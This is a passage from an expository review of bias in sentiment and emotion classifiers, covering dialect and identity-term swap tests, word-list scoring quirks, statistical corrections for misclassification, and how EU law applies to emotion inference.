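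Suppose a lonely man writes a post about his day without mentioning his loneliness. A neutral label may be right if labels should record only what the words express. Better annotators would not help identify his loneliness, since that information is not in the text.

Classifiers mostly miss or misidentify men's feelings, but they attribute anger to AAE tweets whose writers, according to AAE speakers, were not angry. The high agreement among in-group annotators suggests that the text does contain the information about anger and that the classifiers fail to use it correctly. Better labels or training could in principle fix that. Classifiers could make both kinds of error on posts by a Black man who writes in AAE, missing his loneliness in one post and wrongly labeling the next as angry. No one has measured the two errors together. TalkLife's data include gender but not dialect, the Los Angeles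 data include dialect but not the writers' own labels, and Li and colleagues studied only 123 writers, too few to divide by both gender and race.

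## Swapping a name or an identity term

To test for bias by mention, researchers keep a sentence fixed, swap one name or identity term for another, and compare the scores. For example, "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" should get the same score. The test takes little work, because a program can fill one template with hundreds of terms and nobody has to label the results.

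Bias by mention can also harm writers, since people name their own groups when they write about their lives. If a classifier treats "blind" as a negative word, it will score a blind person's account of an ordinary day lower when the writer mentions being blind.

### One score for every sense of a word

The simplest cause is visible in word lists. Venkit and colleagues ran TextBlob on five sentences that differ only in how the speakers describe themselves.

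| Sentence | Polarity |
|---|---|
| I am a beautiful person. | 0.85 |
| I am a tall person. | 0.00 |
| I am a mentally handicapped person. | −0.10 |
| I am a black person. | −0.16 |
| I am a blind person. | −0.50 |

TextBlob takes its scores from a file called en-sentiment.xml, as the code in *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?* shows. The file scores each sense of a word separately, according to Constant's *pattern elements*, a set of notes on the toolkit that includes the file. "Ridiculous", for example, is negative when it means pitiful and positive when it means humorous. TextBlob doesn't identify which sense a writer means. It averages the scores for all the senses and uses the result wherever the word appears. "Black" can describe a person, a coat or a mood, and "blind" can describe eyesight or, as in "blind obedience", a lack of judgment. A single negative sense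 is enough to produce a score like the one for "black", since two neutral senses and one scored at −0.5 would average −0.17.

The gap here comes from how TextBlob turns words into numbers. If sentiment means the writer's feeling, the sentences about being tall, black or blind express none, so all three should score zero.

The size of the scores is a poor guide to attitudes towards each group. "Mentally handicapped", an outdated phrase that many people find offensive, lowers the score less than "blind" does. Two terms tested in one sentence are also a very small sample of the language of disability. Venkit and colleagues cite a broader 2020 study by Hutchinson and colleagues, which found bias against people with disabilities in both sentiment and toxicity models.

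Other lists contain different identity terms. Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023), in *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, note that the tool SentiStrength lists both "gay" and "queer" as negative. VADER and AFINN list neither. Of the 30 identity terms that Ungless and colleagues tested, only three are affected by these two lists: "straight", "same gender loving", which some Black people use of themselves, and "two-spirit", a Native American term. All three get a small boost because both lists score the words "straight", "loving" and "spirit" as positive.

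LIWC produced a gap against queer people without scoring any identity term as negative. It scores a text by the share of its words that fall into each category. In "This woman feels happy", one word in four is positive. In "This transgender bisexual woman feels happy", it is one in six. People usually mention that someone is bisexual but not that someone is straight, so sentences about queer people tend to be longer. Ungless and colleagues found that sentence length accounted for almost a quarter of the variation in LIWC's scores. Their explanation seems incomplete, because extra words reduce the share of a negative word like "miserable" as much as that of a positive word like "happy", and three quarters of the emotion words in their test were negative.

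### Names and gender in 219 systems

A trained model can learn similar scores from context instead of looking them up in a list. If tweets containing a word are usually labelled negative, training gives the word a negative weight. Many models also start from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. A name that often appears near unpleasant words gets an embedding similar to theirs. A classifier can then give the name a lower score even if it never occurs in the labelled training texts.

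Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, looked for such effects in a large share of the systems of the day. They wrote eleven templates, seven with a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with Latoya was heartbreaking", and four without, as in "I saw Latoya in the market". They filled the person slot with 40 first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans, and with 20 phrases such as "my aunt" and "my uncle". With 20 emotion words, this gave 8,640 sentences, which they called the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

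They tested it on entries to a 2018 competition in which teams predicted the emotions in tweets. Fifty teams submitted 219 entries and ran them on the new sentences without knowing their purpose. Each entry predicted either the intensity of one emotion (anger, fear, joy or sadness) or valence (polarity), on a scale from 0 to 1. For each combination of template and emotion word, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score for the 20 African American names with the average for the 20 European American names. For gender, they compared names in the same way and also compared pairs of phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad". The table shows how many entries consistently gave one group higher scores.

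| Score predicted | African American names higher | European American names higher | No significant race difference | Female higher | Male higher | No significant gender difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Valence | 4 | 29 | 3 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

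Most systems gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness and lower scores for joy and valence, so these names were at a disadvantage whichever of the five measures defined sentiment. For gender, the direction of the bias depended on the definition, because most systems gave sentences about women higher valence but also more anger. A company that sorted messages by valence would probably have favoured mentions of women, while one that searched for anger would have flagged them more often. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, since each measure had its own training tweets, and those could differ in how they mention men and women.

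The average differences were small, at most 0.03 for gender and about 0.01 for race among systems with a consistent bias. If a system's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering them all by 0.01 would push about 1 per cent of texts below any given cut-off. But single pairs differed by up to 0.34 when only a gendered word changed. A system with "no significant difference" could still be affected by the names. For fear, the five systems in that group had average differences of 0.017 in each direction, which cancelled out but were larger than those of most systems with a consistent bias.

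Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not establish the cause, but their simple baseline system, which learned only from single words in the competition's training tweets, had a tiny race bias in the opposite direction from most entries. It predicted slightly more anger, fear and sadness for European American names and slightly higher valence for African American ones. The training tweets were therefore probably not the main source of the usual pattern. Most teams had added embeddings, word lists or other tweets, and the bias against African American names may have come from those. Testing this would mean removing each resource in turn from the same system, which the competition entries did not allow.

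### Old and young in real sentences

Invented templates can be stilted, so *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) used 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers. The researchers replaced "old" with "young" in each sentence and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. One sentence described an old guy standing "3 or 4 feet from the tide line", and it scored less positively than the version with a young guy.

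Díaz and colleagues' main result is that sentences with "young" were 66 per cent more likely to get a positive label, relative to a neutral one. They present this as a finding about all the tools together, but their statistical model lets the effect differ between kinds of tool, so the figure strictly applies to word lists whose makers had not validated them on social media. For tools that learn from labelled texts, multiplying the published figures gives 1.66 × 0.59, or 0.98, which is practically no gap. When the tools were tested individually, only four of the 15 were significantly more likely to label the "young" version positive, though a test on 121 pairs could miss a modest effect. Negative labels did not change reliably in the combined analysis.

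To look for the source of the bias, the researchers also trained a simple classifier of their own on more than a million tweets labeled by emoticon. On a slightly larger set of blog sentences, its average probability for a positive label was 0.59 with "young" and 0.52 with "old". When they retrained it without the 13,781 tweets that contained either word, the difference fell from 0.067 to 0.006. This shows that the gap came from those tweets, but the result was almost inevitable, because the classifier treats a text as an unordered collection of words and has almost no information about a word it has never seen.

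Many of the 13,781 tweets were not about people, so the classifier could have learned a negative association with "old" from complaints about old phones and then applied it to old men. That would mix senses of the word, much as TextBlob does. But Díaz and colleagues got similar results from a smaller set of 1,550 tweets with phrases such as "young man" and "older people", so mixed senses are probably not the whole explanation.

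Word embeddings also carried an age bias. One can take the numbers for "stubborn", subtract those for "old", add those for "young" and look up the nearest word. In one set of embeddings, the result was "courageous". Subtracting "young" and adding "old" instead gave "obstinate". When the researchers did this for 500 common adjectives, the sentiment tools rated sentences with the "younger" words positive more often than sentences with the "older" ones. Those ratings are reasonable, since "courageous" is a more positive word than "obstinate". The bias is in what the embeddings associate with age, and any classifier built on them could inherit it.

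### Commercial tools after Google's apology

In 2016, Google began offering a sentiment classifier that other companies could build into their products. Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reports how the classifier rated short statements about identity that a reporter typed in. It rated "I'm Christian" as positive and "I'm a Sikh" as more positive, but "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. It also rated statements about being homosexual or a gay black woman as negative, and a statement about being a dog as neutral. Google apologised, promised to "correct this specific case", and said it was working on its models more broadly.

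A reporter's few sentences can show that a fault exists, but not how widespread it is. According to another news report in the AI Incident Database, Google did not confirm which texts it had used to build the tool, so outsiders could only guess at the cause. Motherboard noted that the tool reliably scored people's names and genders as neutral. An audit that used only names and gendered words might therefore have missed the problem.

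Ungless and colleagues later ran a much larger test on commercial tools from Google, Amazon and IBM, as well as on LIWC, VADER and AFINN. They filled ten of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates with combinations of their 30 identity terms, which gave 29,472 sentences. They expected lower scores for sentences about queer people, but none of the commercial tools showed that overall. Google's scores averaged −0.218 for queer identities and −0.246 for others, and IBM's averaged −0.409 and −0.444. The averages are negative because most of the emotion words are. Amazon's tool returns the probability that a text is negative, which averaged 0.552 for queer identities and 0.614 for others.

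These averages hide differences between identity terms. In Google's tool, adding "gay", "queer", "straight", "asexual" or "transgender" to a sentence had no effect on its score, but adding less common terms did. Amazon's tool followed the same pattern with a somewhat different set of words. Ungless and colleagues suspect that both companies had told their tools to ignore a list of well-known identity terms. They infer this from the scores, since the tools' inner workings are secret, but a model that merely treated the groups fairly would be unlikely to produce identical scores sentence after sentence. *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis*, Ungless's summary for general readers, describes the common identities as "protected" but says that people who call themselves demisexual or same gender loving still get unpredictable results.

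Scores sometimes differed more within the queer community than between queer people and everyone else. Google's tool scored sentences about queer women at −0.250 and those about queer men at −0.201. IBM's tool, which showed no sign of an ignore list, scored sentences about transgender men and women at −0.510 and those about non-binary people at −0.401.

Some terms raised a score for the wrong reason. "Same gender loving" got some of Amazon's most positive ratings, probably because of the word "loving". If so, Amazon's tool made the same mistake as VADER, despite being designed to take account of context. An ignore list can also make other words harder to interpret. In some Black and Latinx queer communities, "sickening" is high praise, and a tool that can't detect who is speaking or being spoken about loses one of the few clues to that meaning.

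### Sentences that mention White people

The swap test works on language models too. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, got a result they did not believe. They filled templates with adjectives for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. Some of their models learned the task from film-review sentences with three labels, and others only received a prompt. For each group, the researchers calculated:

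gap = the group's false positive rate − the average rate of the six groups

A false positive here is any sentence, including a neutral one, that the model wrongly labels positive or negative. On the main set of templates, most of the models trained on reviews wrongly labelled sentences about White people negative more often than average, and all of them wrongly labelled such sentences positive less often than average. Prompted models mostly showed the same pattern, with wider margins of error. Results for sentences about African Americans were similar in many of the tests.

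Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute the models' apparent bias against White people to markedness, the habit of leaving a default group unnamed, rather than to prejudice. American writers say "a Black president" but seldom "a White president", and they are more likely to write "female CEO" than "male CEO". A template that inserts "White" therefore produces a sentence unlike most of the model's training text, and the model may handle it badly. In support, the researchers found a similar pattern for "heterosexual" and, less consistently, for male terms, which also refer to groups that writers usually leave unnamed.

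The account is plausible but untested, as they acknowledge. A direct test would mean training a language model from scratch on text that names every group equally often, which would be very expensive. The account also doesn't explain why the errors lean negative, since unfamiliar wording alone should only make errors more frequent. Perhaps writers tend to spell out "White" when the subject is racism or racial conflict, and the models have learned that pattern. The bias would then be a learned association, as with African American names, and would affect both templates and real posts that mention White people.

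The researchers suggest a simpler check, which is to include a version that names no group, such as "a CEO" beside "a White CEO". Ungless and colleagues' results for IBM allow a rough version of this check. Among queer identities, sentences that did not mention trans status averaged −0.422, those with "cisgender" −0.445, and those with "transgender" −0.510. Compared with sentences that did not mention trans status, the average was 0.023 lower with "cisgender" and 0.088 lower with "transgender". If the first difference is the effect of mentioning anyone's trans status, this markedness explains about a quarter of the gap for "transgender" and leaves about 0.065 unexplained, though the three groups of sentences may differ in other ways.

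It is hard to say how much of this applies to current models. Kohankhaki and colleagues tested nothing larger than Llama-2-13B, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026. They suggest that newer models are less affected, because Llama-3-8B had the smallest spread between groups in wrongly negative labels, at 0.020 against 0.207 for Llama-2-13B. But OPT-125M, an older and far smaller model, had a spread of only 0.039, so the trend is not clear. Törnberg's name experiment covered more recent models but did not test sentiment classification.

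### How far to trust the sentences

Critics of templates doubt that results on sentences like "I made Latoya feel angry", which people are unlikely to tweet, carry over to real writing. In the study of age, Díaz and colleagues also tested 558 sentences they had written themselves and got results similar to those from the blogs, which suggests that results on made-up sentences may carry over. Real sentences also have a drawback, which is that swapping a term can make them unnatural. One blogger's sentence was "Old age is worth waiting for", but "Young age is worth waiting for" makes little sense.

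Ungless and colleagues defend templates because natural posts are not comparable. People who call themselves "demisexual" and people who call themselves "gay" may write about different things in different slang. Some of the phrases in the study, such as "transgender same gender loving woman", are rare in practice. The researchers reply that an identity deserves testing even if people rarely write about it. That seems right for finding faults, but an average over thousands of rare combinations does not estimate how often a classifier will misjudge real posts.

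Using a different word for the same group can change a sentiment score more than switching to a different group. IBM's tool scored "gay" at −0.502 and "homosexual" at −0.406, a difference almost three times as large as the one between queer and non-queer identities. In the study by Kohankhaki and colleagues, sentence counts imply that African Americans appeared under two adjectives and White people under only one, so a result about White people may reflect the word "White" rather than the group. Results also depend on the template. Several models that wrongly labelled sentences about White people negative on the main templates showed hardly any gap between groups on neutral job descriptions, such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". Using many terms and templates helps, provided that researchers publish how the results vary as well as the average.

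Names avoid the oddity of "a White cartoonist", but they carry other information. Lakisha and Betsy may suggest different ages, regions and social classes as well as different races, and some names are rarer in the texts models learn from. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged over 20 names, which reduces the effect of any single name but can't remove a class difference that runs through the whole list. Someone called Lakisha gets the lower score whether the classifier is responding to race or to class, so the harm to her is the same. But the cause might affect the remedy, and it determines whether the claim that the classifier responds to race is correct. Researchers could separate race from class by choosing Black and white names that people associate with the same class, or by comparing names of different classes within one race.

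A more basic problem is that a swap can change what a sentence means. Kohankhaki and colleagues used the template "It was a splendid show of {race_adj} heritage", with the reference label "positive". With "Asian" in the slot, the sentence might describe a festival, but with "White", many readers would think of a white supremacist rally. A negative label for the second version may be more accurate than the reference label, yet the test counts it as an error and as evidence of bias. The same can happen with sentences meant to be neutral. "I'm a Jew", for example, appears in real posts about holidays and about harassment. The bare sentence is still neutral if sentiment means the feeling that the words express. But if sentiment means the feeling that a reader would guess from experience, a difference in scores might be accurate, and anyone who objects to it is objecting to that definition.

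If people judged each filled-in sentence without seeing its counterpart, their judgements would show which swaps keep the sentence's meaning. Kohankhaki and colleagues prefer to avoid inserting group words. They point to studies such as Sap and colleagues' work on offensive tweets, where group membership came from users' own statements or their dialect. Those studies avoid artificial sentences, but they measure bias related to the author's group, so they can't replace a test of bias related to the group mentioned in the text.

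## When sentiment scores are used to study or judge groups

People who use sentiment classifiers, such as pollsters and companies, usually compare label counts across thousands of texts rather than study single texts. If the classifier makes more mistakes on one group's texts, the counts may show a difference between groups that doesn't exist.

### From wrong labels to a false difference

The posts that a classifier labels angry include angry posts it has caught and calm posts it has mislabelled. The true positive rate is the share of angry posts that it catches. The share of all posts that it labels angry is then:

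observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose that 20 per cent of posts are angry in both SAE and AAE, and that the classifier detects 80 per cent of the angry posts in each. Only the false positive rates differ, at 25 per cent for SAE and 60 per cent for AAE. Dorn and colleagues measured these rates for SpanEmo on tweets with few and many AAE features, respectively.

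| Per 1,000 posts | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Angry posts | 200 | 200 |
| Angry posts labelled angry | 160 | 160 |
| Calm posts labelled angry | 200 | 480 |
| All posts labelled angry | 360 | 640 |

The observed rates are 36 and 64 per cent, and the whole 28-point gap is error. The Los Angeles map shows more predicted anger in Black neighbourhoods, which could have happened even if people were equally angry everywhere.

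The same errors also hide real changes. If anger rises from 20 to 30 per cent in both groups, the observed rate goes from 36 to 41.5 per cent for SAE, but only from 64 to 66 per cent for AAE. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the AAE writers were angrier all along and that the news had hardly affected them.

### Recovering the true rate

Someone who knows the error rates can run the formula backwards:

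true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For SAE this gives (0.36 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25), and for AAE (0.64 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60), both of which equal 0.20. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate from imperfect blood tests how many people have had an infection, as in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021). It can also be applied to language models' judgments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar, and corrected the total using 164 pairs with reference labels.

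The correction needs reference labels for a separate sample of each group's texts. The angry texts in each sample give that group's true positive rate, and the calm ones give its false positive rate. If a researcher instead uses one sample that mixes the two groups in equal numbers, the false positive rate is 42.5 per cent. Using that figure for both groups gives a corrected anger rate of 57 per cent for AAE and −17 per cent for SAE, which widens the false gap from 28 points to about 75. The negative rate at least warns the researcher that something is wrong. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula produces a negative rate whenever the observed rate is below the assumed false positive rate.

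Even with separate samples, the correction is unreliable when the classifier is poor. Dividing by 0.20, as for AAE, multiplies any error in the observed rate by five. If the researcher estimates each false positive rate from 200 calm posts, chance alone could easily put the AAE estimate anywhere from 53 to 67 per cent. The corrected anger rate would then range from 41 per cent down to an impossible −23 per cent. For SAE, the same number of posts gives a corrected rate of about 10 to 28 per cent. Researchers therefore need the most labelled data for the group that the classifier treats worst, but that group usually has the least available.

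The result also depends on who labelled the reference sample. If outsiders mistake calm AAE posts for angry ones, the correction recovers the rate of anger that outsiders perceive. The correction assumes that error rates are the same in the labelled sample and the full collection. Error rates measured on Los Angeles tweets from 2010 to 2014 may not hold for customer emails in 2026.

### Errors inside a statistical model

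Social scientists often use the labels in a regression, a model that relates one variable to several others. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023) tried this with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 448,000 comments from news sites that people had also labelled by hand. Perspective's labels matched the human ones 92 per cent of the time, but it was somewhat more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if it disclosed someone's race or ethnicity (a correlation of 0.12).

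TeBlunthuis and colleagues then asked how toxicity related to the number of likes a comment received and to whether it disclosed an identity. Using Perspective's labels, they found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but they could not detect this relationship using the human labels. A researcher who had only the classifier's labels would have published a finding that came from its errors. The same statistical problem can arise with sentiment scores.

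Labelling errors that depend on the group can push a result in any direction. Many researchers believe that labelling errors can only weaken a real relationship, so any finding that survives them must be sound. TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that this holds in a simple case, with one explanatory variable and random errors. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a regression that uses predicted labels as its outcome is unbiased only if the errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. A classifier that overpredicts anger in AAE breaks this condition if the regression includes race or a neighbourhood variable related to race.

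Few researchers deal with the problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that had used trained text classifiers. Most (85 per cent) reported some measure of accuracy, but only 19 per cent said explicitly that their classifier mislabelled texts, and one corrected for it. Language models add another risk because different models err in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that switching models halfway through a project could reverse the conclusion even if the analysis stays the same.

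Newer corrections avoid dividing by a small number. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduces one called design-based supervised learning, in which people label a random sample of the texts. In the simplest form, used to estimate an average, the researcher measures the classifier's average error in that sample and subtracts it from the classifier's average over all the texts. In the invented AAE example, the classifier overstates anger by 44 points, so the corrected figure is 64 − 44 = 20. The method works for any pattern of classifier error, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are right.

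The subtraction can't make a bad classifier useful, though. With 500 hand-labelled AAE posts, it has a margin of error of about 5 points. The labels alone would give about 3.5, so the researcher would do better to ignore the classifier. More complex versions first use the human labels to improve the predictions, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for several methods. All of these methods correct averages and relationships, but they don't correct the label on any one person's text.

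### "Black" in nine collections of text

Researchers also use sentiment scores to study how large collections of text portray different groups. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) examined ten collections that developers use to train language models and similar systems. They excluded one collection of computer code and used TextBlob to score sentences in the other nine that contained terms for gender, religion or race. The racial terms combined a word such as "black" with one such as "woman" or "people". Most terms appeared in sentences that were neutral or slightly positive on average, but sentences with "black" were more negative in all nine collections.

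The word list could produce some of this result by itself. TextBlob scores "black" at about −0.16, whether the sentence praises a Black woman or insults her, and it averages the scores of the words it recognises in a sentence. If the only other scored word has +0.20, adding "black" lowers the sentence's score from 0.20 to 0.02. If there are three other scored words, each at +0.20, the score falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

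This is an inference from how TextBlob works, which Elazar and colleagues did not test. It is consistent with their finding similar results in collections as different as scientific papers and image captions, because TextBlob applies the same penalty for "black" in every collection. Some of the collections share documents, though, which makes the uniformity slightly less impressive. Even if the inference is right, the texts could well be more hostile to Black people. Setting the entry for "black" to zero and rescoring the sentences would show how much of the gap remained.

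The method of calculation affects the scores for other terms too. Elazar and colleagues found weakly positive sentiment for most terms, while an earlier analysis that they compare with theirs found weakly negative sentiment. The earlier analysis scored only the words that most often appeared near each term.

A word list can be biased even though nobody trained it on labelled texts. *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024) recommends word lists because they avoid this training. The paper's own model, trained on Polish political texts, gave politicians' names different polarity scores depending on their party. Removing the 459 training texts that mentioned those politicians reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A list of ordinary words avoids annotators' reactions to particular politicians, but it can still give a non-neutral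 score to a word such as "black", as TextBlob's does.

### Polarity and portrayal

A positive score does not mean that a text portrays people well. Dunlap and McCoy had GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Llama generate tweets and invented interviews in AAE. In the interviews, each model played an African American man or woman from a given city telling their life story. Compared with AAE from people, VADER scored the text from GPT-4o-mini much higher and the text from Gemma and Llama slightly higher.

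Dunlap and McCoy then read ten interviews from each model. The prompt had not mentioned poverty or crime, but the stories repeatedly featured absent fathers, gangs and drug dealers on the corner. In the more cheerful ones, the speaker escaped through basketball or the army. GPT-4o-mini wrote "man, I loved that sport. It was an escape". Words like "loved" raise a sentence's score even when the sentence helps build a stereotype. The interviews also included pride in Black history and mentoring of younger people, and the sampled tweets were mostly free of these themes. Some of GPT-4o-mini's advantage over people may come from cleaner vocabulary.

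Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, proposed a separate measure, regard, for how a text portrays a group. A text has positive regard for a group if it makes readers think well of the group, and negative regard if it makes them think badly of it. They use "sentiment" to mean only the overall polarity of the language. With XYZ standing for any group, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard. Two popular sentiment tools labelled "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" neutral, because the insult comes from the job, not from any emotional word.

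Sheng and colleagues tested how often sentiment and regard differ by having GPT-2 and an older Google model complete openings such as "The gay person was known for". They replaced the group's name with "XYZ" so that annotators could not react to it, and three people labelled each of 360 completions for sentiment and regard. The researchers kept the 302 on which a majority gave a clear positive, neutral or negative label.

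| Correlation | Openings about respect | Openings about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment labels and human regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER scores and human regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 |

When a text describes someone with adjectives, its sentiment is almost the same as its regard, meaning how it portrays that person. The two differ when the portrayal depends on the person's job. VADER also makes errors in measuring sentiment itself.

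Sheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict regard. Its rate of negative labels on GPT-2's completions varied more between groups than VADER's did, so an audit that relies on sentiment may understate how badly a model portrays some people. When the openings were about jobs, the completions showed more negative regard for Black people, women and gay people than for White people, men and straight people. The classifier was right about 78 per cent of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences, so the margin of error is about 15 points.

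Regard does not capture every stereotype either. A reader may well admire the boy who escaped through basketball. The problem in the generated interviews is that so many speakers have the same story. A sentiment or regard score for a single sentence can't show that repetition.

### Why reweighting does not help

Pollsters know that their samples contain too many people of some kinds and too few of others, and they correct for it by giving the missing kinds more weight. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing the pulse of the pandemic*, did the same for sentiment. They scored 4.8 million American tweets about COVID-19 with VADER, classed each user as negative, neutral or positive, and used software to guess users' age and gender from their profiles. The weight for each of eight groups was:

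weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the Twitter users

Women over 40 made up 25.3 per cent of the population but only 9.4 per cent of the users, so each of those users counted as about 2.7 people. The weighting had a modest effect. Averaged over the states, it raised the share of negative users from 28.8 to 29.0 per cent. Vermont had the largest rise, from 20.6 to 22.0 per cent, while the share in Texas fell from 29.2 to 28.2 per cent. The weights were rough, since the software identified people's age group correctly only 42 per cent of the time in tests, and they did not adjust for race or dialect.

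Weighting corrects the mix of groups in a sample, but not the errors in each group's observed rate. In the invented example, suppose AAE writers are 10 per cent of the users and 20 per cent of the population. Before weighting, the overall rate of anger is 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 64, or 38.8 per cent. After weighting, it is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 64, or 41.6 per cent. The true rate is 20 per cent, so weighting has made the estimate worse, because it gives more influence to the group with the higher error rate. The researcher has to correct each group's rate before applying the weights.

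Lin and colleagues found differences by age and gender too, with girls under 18 the most negative group. Some of the gender differences could come from VADER's errors, since Smirnov and colleagues found that it misclassifies men's posts more often than women's. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check their index against government surveys, which at the time measured anxiety and depression rather than sentiment, and they suggest asking people directly.

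### Documented uses and known harm

The clearest documented uses are in public opinion and health research. Plisiecki and colleagues list published studies that used sentiment analysis to predict elections, measure opinion on social issues, assess suicide risk and automate feedback in online therapy. In public opinion research, the harm researchers have demonstrated is to findings, as with the false link between likes and toxicity. In health, a tool that misses loneliness in men's posts could plausibly miss men who need help, but showing this would require following patients, and Smirnov and colleagues tested only posts.

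In customer service, Budapest Bank used software to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that this broke several rules of European data protection law and told the bank to stop analysing emotions, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The case did not concern dialect, but a company that sorted written complaints by anger would probably treat AAE customers differently. It is hard to say how, because some companies might answer angry customers first and others might flag them as abusive.

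The evidence on hiring comes from Törnberg's experiment, in which language models rated AAE writers as less hireable. No employer acted on these ratings. If one did, statistical corrections would not protect the applicant. The company could use them to estimate how much its model underrates AAE speakers on average, but not to identify which rejected applicants the model had misjudged.

### What European law covers

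The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the workplace includes recruitment, but the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data (physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or a voice). Both FPF and the law firm CMS, in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, report that the guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text.

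An employer may therefore not use software to infer anger from an applicant's voice, but the ban does not cover software that infers anger from the text of the applicant's cover letter. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban does cover emotions inferred from keystrokes, which are based on how a person types rather than what the words mean. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

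*Recital 44*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that emotional expression varies "considerably across cultures and situations" and that the systems may discriminate. The lawmakers' reasons for the ban also apply to text, because sentiment classifiers can misread AAE.

The Act can still apply to text classifiers. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, whatever kind of data it works on. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, check their training data and allow human oversight. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amendment has moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mostly provided more time and left the Act's problems in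 place.

Data protection law may apply more broadly. FPF notes that the Hungarian authority treated the bank's voice recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. On that reasoning, a regulator could also object to emotion analysis of a customer's emails, though the Budapest Bank decision dealt only with speech.

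## What has been tried to reduce the gap

Developers can try to narrow the gap by changing the definition of sentiment, the labels or word list, the model, or the text the model receives. Researchers have tested changes to models much more than changes to definitions. They have seldom checked the results against AAE speakers' own judgements of sentiment.

### Asking for something more specific

The easiest change is to have the annotators' instructions ask separately how the writer feels and what the writer thinks of a named target, and allow "neutral" and "cannot tell" as answers. For "I divorced his ass", an annotator could then answer "cannot tell" for the writer's feeling and "negative" for her opinion of the man.

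A "cannot tell" option stops outsiders from guessing, but it can leave less AAE data for training. Suppose outsiders choose it for 300 of 1,000 AAE posts and 50 of 1,000 SAE posts. If the developer drops those posts, the classifier learns AAE only from the 700 posts that outsiders felt able to label. Sending the other 300 to AAE speakers avoids the loss, but the developer has to find and pay them.

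*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used an annotation form with separate questions for sentiment and toxic wording. Three AAE speakers labelled the sentiment of 2,000 tweets as positive, neutral or negative. They also marked whether each tweet had no toxic-looking wording, toxic-looking wording with a harmless meaning, or toxic wording with a hostile meaning. They could flag tweets they could not reliably understand. The paper does not report the answers to either question. Comparing the answers with the classifiers' labels could show how often harmless swearing leads to a negative label.

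Venkit and colleagues recommend that developers document such choices, and they offer a sheet of ten questions to serve as a nutrition label for sentiment classifiers. The first two questions cover the definition of sentiment and the framework for measuring it. The third is whether the work, its training data and its algorithm are open to the public. The next three cover the intended uses and users, including users outside language technology. The last four cover tests for sociodemographic bias, advice from experts in other fields, cultural differences in how people interpret sentiment, and steps taken to reduce bias.

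Venkit and colleagues did not test whether developers who fill in the sheet build less biased classifiers. The sheet would at least show when developers withhold code or data, which is common. Of the 43 models they reviewed, only 15 came with source code and 16 with training data. But openness does not remove bias. VADER's definition, word list and code are all public, and it still lowers the score of "I divorced his ass". The sheet also has no question that directly covers whose feeling the score represents or who supplied the labels, so a developer could answer all ten questions without mentioning that no annotator spoke AAE.

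### A word list for AAE

Kimberly Baxter of New York University and Maxine Van Doren of the University of California San Diego proposed a more direct fix, an open sentiment dictionary of AAE. According to their grant abstract, published by the Social Science Research Council, they planned to take words from AAE tweets and have online workers rate how positive or negative each one is. The abstract is undated and gives no results.

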